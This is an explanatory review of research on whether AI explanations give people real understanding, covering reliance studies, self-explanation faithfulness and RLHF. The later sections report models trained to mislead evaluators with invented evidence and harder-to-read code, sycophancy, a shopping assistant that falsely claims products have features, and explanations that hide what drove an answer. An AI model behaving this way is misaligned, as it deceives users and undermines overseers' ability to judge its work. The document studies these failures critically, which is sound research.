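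To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't answer more questions correctly. The participants knew little about the subjects, so even when they suspected an answer was wrong, they usually couldn't find the right one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. Honest wording might be more useful to people who can look something up or ask an expert when they see a warning.

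Readers may also miss useful signals in the text. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, compared the features of explanations that predicted whether the AI was right with those that predicted whether people trusted it. A language model's rating of the reasoning's coherence predicted correctness 72% of the time. People's trust was more closely tied to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

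### Sources and contradictions

Quotations and links can be useful if people follow them up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no style questions based on surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links, which were real and mostly accurate. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong.

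| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it for wrong ones.

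Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. As with the helpfulness ratings, responses with an explanation and no sources scored just as well when the answer was wrong, averaging 5.5 out of 7 in both cases.

Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people wrote a question they would like to ask if it came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one. This fits Nguyen's claim that a feeling of clarity ends inquiry. Part of the drop is trivial, though, because an explanation already answers the obvious follow-up question, "why?"

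Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

People may look at evidence more readily when it is easier to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 208 people fact-checked claims with the help of an AI model, Qwen2.5-14B, and could open boxes containing the source documents beside its verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named this evidence as most useful, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. In an early trial, people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a five-minute limit. The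 documents were a click away and bore directly on the claim, which is seldom true of links under a chatbot's answer.

An explanation can also show that its answer is wrong by contradicting it. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues did this. The one about Brazil said "yes" but put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million in South America, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. Most people either missed the contradictions or didn't act on them. Because there were only three such explanations, other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference in agreement.

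### Starting with a right answer

People can abandon a correct answer after an AI explains a wrong one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants first chose correctly and then saw the AI suggest a wrong answer. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 37% for those with experience.

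*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a far lower figure. Wrong AI advice misled people in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer, and they more often went wrong by ignoring good advice. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 1.7% is a share of all cases in which people started out right, whether or not the AI contradicted them, while the 73% covers only cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted them. The 1.7% could be low because the AI seldom contradicted people who were right, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a convincing wrong answer.

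### What changes as AI improves

Most of these studies deliberately used an AI that was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. The newest model in any of them was GPT-5, and stronger models have since replaced it.

With one-sided arguments, readers accepted 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. If the AI were right 95% of the time instead of half the time, their false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) would fall from 44% to about 4%, even if they still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

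But their doubts become less useful. Of 1,000 answers from the better AI, these readers would reject about 238 right ones and 21 wrong ones. They would do better to accept everything, unless accepting a wrong answer is at least 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot, because an improving model probably stops making obvious mistakes first, and developers are more likely to fix errors that somebody has noticed. If readers accepted 90% of the remaining errors, they would find wrong answers convincing more often than right ones. The likelihood ratio would be 0.83, so finding an answer convincing would be slight evidence that it was wrong. Readers would still accept far fewer errors than before, about 45 in every 1,000 answers instead of 290.

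None of the studies above compared how well people catch the errors of a weaker and a stronger model on the same questions, so this is still a conjecture. The surprising-facts questions show that it can happen, since people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined a related case, where people answered 122 questions that the AI was unsure about. The AI's suggestion was right on 46 of them. People adopted it 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so only about 43% of the suggestions they adopted were right. Sending an AI's hardest cases to a person is a common safeguard, but it gave limited protection here.

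How much people check also depends on how good they think the AI is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, V the minutes spent checking it, and k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Then

chance of missing an error = q × e^(−V/k)

Each further minute of checking finds about 1/k of the errors still hidden. If a missed error loses c minutes later and fixing it now takes R minutes, checking is worthwhile until the chance of a missed error falls to k/(c − R). This threshold doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, q. With k = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, a careful worker checks for about 18 minutes when 30% of drafts contain an error and about four minutes when 2% do. Either way, about 0.85% of finished drafts still contain an error. A better AI saves this worker time but doesn't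 make the work more accurate until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

A worker who believes an AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will stop checking too soon. As long as the worker still checks some of the output, ten times as many errors get through. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer instead of people. When the prompt understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Persuasive explanations could have a similar effect on people by making an AI seem more accurate than it is.

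Another assumption of the model is that errors stay equally easy to find. If the remaining errors take ten minutes to find instead of five, even the careful worker's miss rate doubles to 1.7%.

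## Does an explanation that feels clear tell people how the AI works?

Someone can know that an AI's answer is right without knowing how the AI reached it. This may not matter for a single answer, but it matters more to a bank manager who wants to know how an AI will treat next month's applicants. Explanations are supposed to help with such predictions, and people usually feel that they do. But when researchers ask people to predict what the AI will do next, many do little better than guess. People in these studies receive ready-made explanations, although some still have to work out the AI's general rule themselves.

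### Predicting instead of rating

Asking people whether they understand an AI is the easiest test, but it measures only their sense of understanding. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study, for example, felt they understood DeepSeek R1 better after reading arguments written by a different model.

Forward simulation is a test of understanding in which people predict an AI's output from its explanations. Suppose an AI rejects a loan application and the explanation gives two missed payments as the reason. Someone who understands the AI should be able to predict whether it would approve the same applicant without the missed payments, and the AI's decision on that application shows whether they were right. A wrong prediction shows that the person can't yet tell how the AI will behave, but not whether the explanation was false or the person misread it.

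People can predict an AI correctly without understanding how it works. If the AI is usually right, they can predict its answer by working out the right answer themselves, so researchers should compare predictions made with and without the explanation. People can also pick up a useful pattern without knowing the AI's rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, treat the prediction test as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a simple experiment is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

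### Lenders who thought they understood

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) seems to be the first systematic test of whether AI explanations produce the illusion of explanatory depth that psychologists had found with zips and can openers. Participants played private lenders on an invented website, where an AI predicted the chance that each borrower would miss a payment. The AI combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow, so the explanation instead showed each fact about a borrower in red if it raised the predicted risk and in blue if it lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

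Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the AI used, a 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much each fact mattered and how the facts combined. After exploring the explanations, they wrote an account of how the AI worked and then answered eight test questions. In six, they placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Finally, they saw how they had done. One group of 107 people did this online, and another 40 did it on a video call with a moderator.

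| Average rating of understanding | Online (107) | With moderator (40) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Neither group's average confidence rating fell after they answered the questions, even though they got most of them wrong. The online group lost confidence only after seeing the results, when 67% of them lowered their rating. They ended up less confident than before they had seen any explanation.

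The moderated group also lost confidence when they wrote their accounts, perhaps because they tried harder. They spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with under seven in the online group. But the two groups came from different places, so effort may not be the only reason.

The test was hard. Participants missed the correct answer by a little over one band on average, compared with 1.7 bands for guessing, so they had learned something. A person could know which facts matter most, which earns a rating of 4, and still choose the wrong band. The results therefore show that people expected to do better than they did, but don't prove that a rating of 4.75 was too high. Because nobody took the test without the explanations, we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

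Each explanation covers one borrower, so participants had to generalise from a few cases. Some of those who thought aloud came up with rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, was also affecting the prediction.

### How wrong can a heat map be?

Chromik and colleagues could not say exactly how their AI worked, so they couldn't vary how accurate its explanations were. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pretend AI. They generated wiggly curves and hid a peak or a valley in each, among random bumps of similar size. The pretend AI labelled a curve A if it contained the hidden peak and B if it contained the valley. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the label, but people still had to check whether that part was a peak or a valley.

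For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For the other three groups, the experimenters shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. The 200 participants, about 50 per group, practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's label after each one. They then predicted its labels for 20 more curves without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Labels predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood the AI |
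|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. It was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the statistical test ruled out a further drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct explanations was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from about 15 points worse to 2 points better.

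Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold below which making an explanation less accurate does no further harm. A simpler reading is that people in the 70% group were already almost guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. Either way, a heat map that is mostly right can be nearly useless. Nobody in the 70% or 55% groups got more than 75% of the labels right.

Their sense of understanding fell much less. In the group with the worst explanations, where people's predictions were barely better than a coin flip, more than a third still agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

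Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the AI's rule. Nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without knowing why it worked, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

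Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who felt they understood predicted more accurately. In the group given fully correct explanations, accuracy correlated weakly to moderately with five ratings of the explanation (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

This is almost inevitable in the 70% and 55% groups. Their scores varied only slightly more than they would have if people had guessed by tossing coins, so there was little real understanding for the ratings to reflect. The 85% group is more informative because some of its members did predict well, and their ratings were still almost unrelated to how well they did. But with about 50 people in a group, each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.3 in either direction, and this analysis was exploratory. If the pattern is real, users usually can't tell whether their feeling of understanding means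 anything, because they seldom know how accurate an explanation is.

### Accurate charts and fluent commentary

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models that predicted disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave them enough information to assess and one that it didn't, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart ranking the importance of seven medical measurements shows which one the model relies on most, but not whether raising a person's insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

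People were good at reading two of the four kinds of explanation. They correctly judged what the explanation showed 85% of the time for a chart of how the prediction changed with two measurements, and 68% of the time for the importance chart. The figure was 53% for a description of the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and 50% for a display of the whole model. But people were worst at recognizing what they could not infer from the two charts they read best. Overall, they chose "cannot infer" for about two of eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. With the importance chart and the display of the whole model, people who missed these limits were also more confident than people who recognized them.

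This result covers only four kinds of explanation, each with its own questions, so it doesn't establish that clearer explanations always mislead more. Some people may also have answered from general knowledge. One statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would believe without looking at a chart.

Developers might try to fix confusing charts by adding a few plain-English paragraphs. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested commentary written by GPT-5.6 Sol for seven charts on topics such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. The study recruited 128 people in August 2026, and each rated every chart with and without the commentary. On a five-point scale, the commentary raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the model's prediction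 from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose sense of understanding rose more also gained more trust, and this link accounted for nearly all of the average gain in trust.

Truss and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the models better. They acknowledge that the commentary may have produced an illusion of understanding. The link with trust is also open to interpretation because the same people gave both ratings, and liking the commentary might have raised both.

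The commentary on the circuit boards also mentioned that such heat maps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works. Readers' sense of understanding rose most on that chart. But the same text warned that the heat map showed where the AI had found a problem and not why, which is the sort of limit that Xuan and colleagues' participants missed. A few prediction questions would have shown whether readers understood the warning.

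### When a model gives its own reasons

A chatbot's written explanation of its own behaviour is easier to read than a heat map. But the explanation may leave out what caused the answer, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1.

Researchers have often looked for such omissions by adding a cue to a question, such as a note on a chemistry question that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches from A to C but gives only chemical reasons, its explanation has left out what changed its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from work in 2023 to tests of reasoning models in 2025. Two of the papers it covers state in their titles that models "don't always say what they think".

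These tests have become less useful because newer models follow planted cues less often. If a model ignores the professor's note, researchers can't see whether its explanation would have disclosed the note's influence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same prompt, so one run isn't enough to tell whether its explanations are faithful. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so the request may change the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

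Mayne and colleagues found explanations that omitted a factor the researchers had not planted. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, but the explanation had not mentioned sex. A single pair of answers could be due to chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

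Readers may also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning text mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four options, on 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Their accuracy was unrelated to how well they expected to do.

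One question shows why this was so difficult. In a problem about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints, the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model could presumably still find the distance in the original problem.

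The deletion test partly measures what leads a model to write one sentence next instead of another, and the arithmetic might come out the same whichever sentence it writes. The test shows that people can't tell from the text alone which sentences the model depended on, which they would need to know to use the text as a record of how it reached its answer. It doesn't show that people misread the calculation.

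### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. Mayne and colleagues tested this with forward simulation, but with AI models as the predictors instead of people. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

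score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed a third of its errors and score 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how the models would behave. The average score was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even after reading the explanation.

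Some of these failures are unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. Repeated runs suggested that even a perfect predictor could score only 78% for one version of Qwen 3. The actual score was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps because it contains information about the model that an outsider lacks. They replaced models' explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by about two to four percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that an outsider could have supplied by giving a sensible reason for the answer.

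In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Each phase had 700 predictions, so a gain of two percentage points is only 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from doing the task a second time. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might write more informative explanations. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether self-explanations help people predict what a model will do, and the benefit was small at best.

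The volunteers' comments help explain why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. At other times, volunteers relied on a detail that was irrelevant to that question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. In cases like this, volunteers sometimes changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

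AI judges gained far more from the explanations than people did, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Some of the difference may come from a greater willingness to guess, since the judges could also decide that the follow-up answer couldn't be inferred. On questions with two possible answers, the judges agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. So the encouraging results from Mayne and colleagues' AI predictors may not carry over to human readers.

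Lack and colleagues would go further and discourage people from asking a model for its reasons. This seems too strong for developers, who can collect thousands of explanations, check them against what the model does next and measure how often they mislead. The advice is more reasonable for a user with one explanation and no follow-up test. That user is in a similar position to Hong and Roth's volunteers, who became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

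## Does training on human feedback reward answers for feeling convincing?

Raters, like users, judge answers that a model gives them. A convincing explanation that misleads a user leaves one person with a wrong belief, but one that misleads a rater can also change the model, because developers train models to produce more of what raters prefer. Training could therefore make a model's answers much more convincing but only slightly more accurate. Researchers have seen something like this in small models, although the best-known experiment had a serious flaw.

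### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an answer is correct, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward is how raters judge the answer in practice, when they have a few minutes and rely on shortcuts. The training reward is the score the model learns from, which usually comes from a reward model that imitates raters.

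Developers want the oracle reward to rise, but only the training reward shapes the model. If some incorrect answers score highly, training will tend to produce them. Sometimes the failure is obvious, as with a model Wen and colleagues mention that earned a high automatic score for summaries people could barely read. It is harder to notice when the reward model shares people's weaknesses, because the people who check the finished model may be fooled too.

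### Keeping the best of 16 answers

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes many answers to the same question. The answers vary in accuracy, with a variance of 1, and in how clear they feel, with a variance of 4. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, and they are independent, so clear answers are no more accurate than confusing ones. Raters notice both qualities and add them up:

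score = accuracy + clarity

The score has a variance of 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.95 points. Accuracy supplies a fifth of the variance in the score, so it gets a fifth of the gain:

gain in accuracy = 3.95 × 1/5 ≈ 0.8

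gain in clarity = 3.95 × 4/5 ≈ 3.2

These raters value a point of accuracy as much as a point of clarity, and their choices make the answers more accurate. But a developer who could select for accuracy alone would have gained 1.77 points of accuracy, more than twice the gain from the raters' choices.

The wrong answers that the developer keeps are a bigger concern. If "wrong" means an accuracy below zero, half of the original answers are wrong, but only about a fifth of the kept ones are. These wrong answers have an average clarity of about 4.0, compared with about 3.0 for the right ones that are kept, because an inaccurate answer has to feel unusually clear to beat 15 others. Clarity was unrelated to accuracy before the selection, but among the kept answers, higher clarity is a sign that an answer is wrong.

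In reality, clear answers are probably somewhat more accurate than confusing ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between clarity and accuracy, accuracy would rise by about 1.1 points instead of 0.8, but the selected wrong answers would still feel clearer on average than the right ones. Training also adjusts a model gradually instead of picking from 16 finished answers, though researchers often use such selection as a simple stand-in for training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) varies the number of answers to control how strongly selection favours high reward.

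### Learning to convince evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect with real people and two models of about seven billion parameters each, small by current standards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

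The reading model was trained with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments like these. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests for each program.

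The researchers then paid people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They hired 35 experienced readers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These readers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

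| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

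The reading model learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Before training, it often invented irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After training, the evidence it invented supported its argument. When asked about the effects of making academic journals free to read, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

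In programming, the model became convincing in a different way. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The programs that fooled people were therefore probably less clear than the ones that didn't. Training had rewarded programs for getting past a quick check, whether or not they gave evaluators a feeling of insight.

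### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the reading model received only the first part of each story, about a tenth of an average one. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from that excerpt. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

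The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had little basis for scoring correctness. In the invented example, this would be like removing accuracy from the score, so training could raise the score only by making the arguments more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

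They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a lot.

Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators realistically have limited information. This is a fair defence of using a reward model without access to the story, since many raters wouldn't read it either, but a weaker defence of withholding the story from the model being trained. A developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold it.

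The original figures still show how much more often a model can fool people once it has learned to argue well. But neither they nor the rerun show whether RLHF has this effect when a model can learn the right answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. As in the example with 16 answers, accuracy could have risen while the remaining errors became harder to spot.

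They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task, where the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

### What raters prefer

Better code can't solve the problem if raters reward the wrong qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors. They told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and also checked a sample of answers themselves.

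| | Crowdworkers found factual errors | Researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative answers | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious answers | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the authoritative answers may not really have been less accurate. But crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers, compared with 24.6% for the researchers, and that difference is too large to be chance.

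Different crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and the answers that seemed more assertive got much higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate set of answers, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did.

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 choices that crowdworkers made between pairs of answers, taken from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people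 chose. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they had a model write 4,096 persuasive answers endorsing it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored these false answers higher than corrections without explanations 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations higher than the false answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared explained corrections with the false answers also usually chose the truth, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

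The raters' preference for explanations therefore helped them choose true answers here. A bare correction lost to a persuasive falsehood partly because it gave no reasons, and adding true reasons usually reversed the result. The preference becomes dangerous when a false explanation is as convincing as the true one and raters don't know enough to choose between them and, like these crowdworkers, can't look anything up.

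None of these studies measured whether answers gave raters a feeling of insight. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, Hosking and colleagues asked about quality and assertiveness, and Sharma and colleagues recorded only which answer people chose. The link between insight and reward is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because the people in Palod and colleagues' study mostly accepted answers when they found the explanation helpful, and found explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally helpful. If raters behave the same way, training will reward explanations that feel helpful. But raters could also prefer assertive answers because they assume a confident writer knows more, or agreeable answers because agreement is pleasant, without feeling any insight.

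### Training on satisfaction

Training a model on how satisfied people feel can make it less truthful even when it has the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shopping assistant built on a small Llama model. A user wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant sometimes had information showing that the cheapest product lacked it. The researchers compared the assistant before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

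| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say a product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a shopper learned very little from the claim. More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses still received the top satisfaction rating.

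Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and found that its claims depended less on those beliefs after training. It didn't seem to have become confused about the products. It also made more statements that misled users by telling them only part of the truth, and after training these statements did almost twice as much harm to people's purchasing decisions. As in the programming task, though, the assistant only had to tell people what they hoped to hear, and didn't need to make anything feel clearer.

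Users saw a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday the 25th. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

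The update had added a new training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But together with other changes, it weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much of the problem came from the new reward. In its first statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

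Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. In this case, the testers' feeling was the one worth trusting. They had spent a long time with earlier models and were looking for faults, and their sense that something was wrong led them to question the model instead of accepting it.

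Users may struggle to notice sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A thumbs-up from these users would reward the model for sycophancy they had failed to notice.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They used an AI grader to assess how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim warranted agreement.

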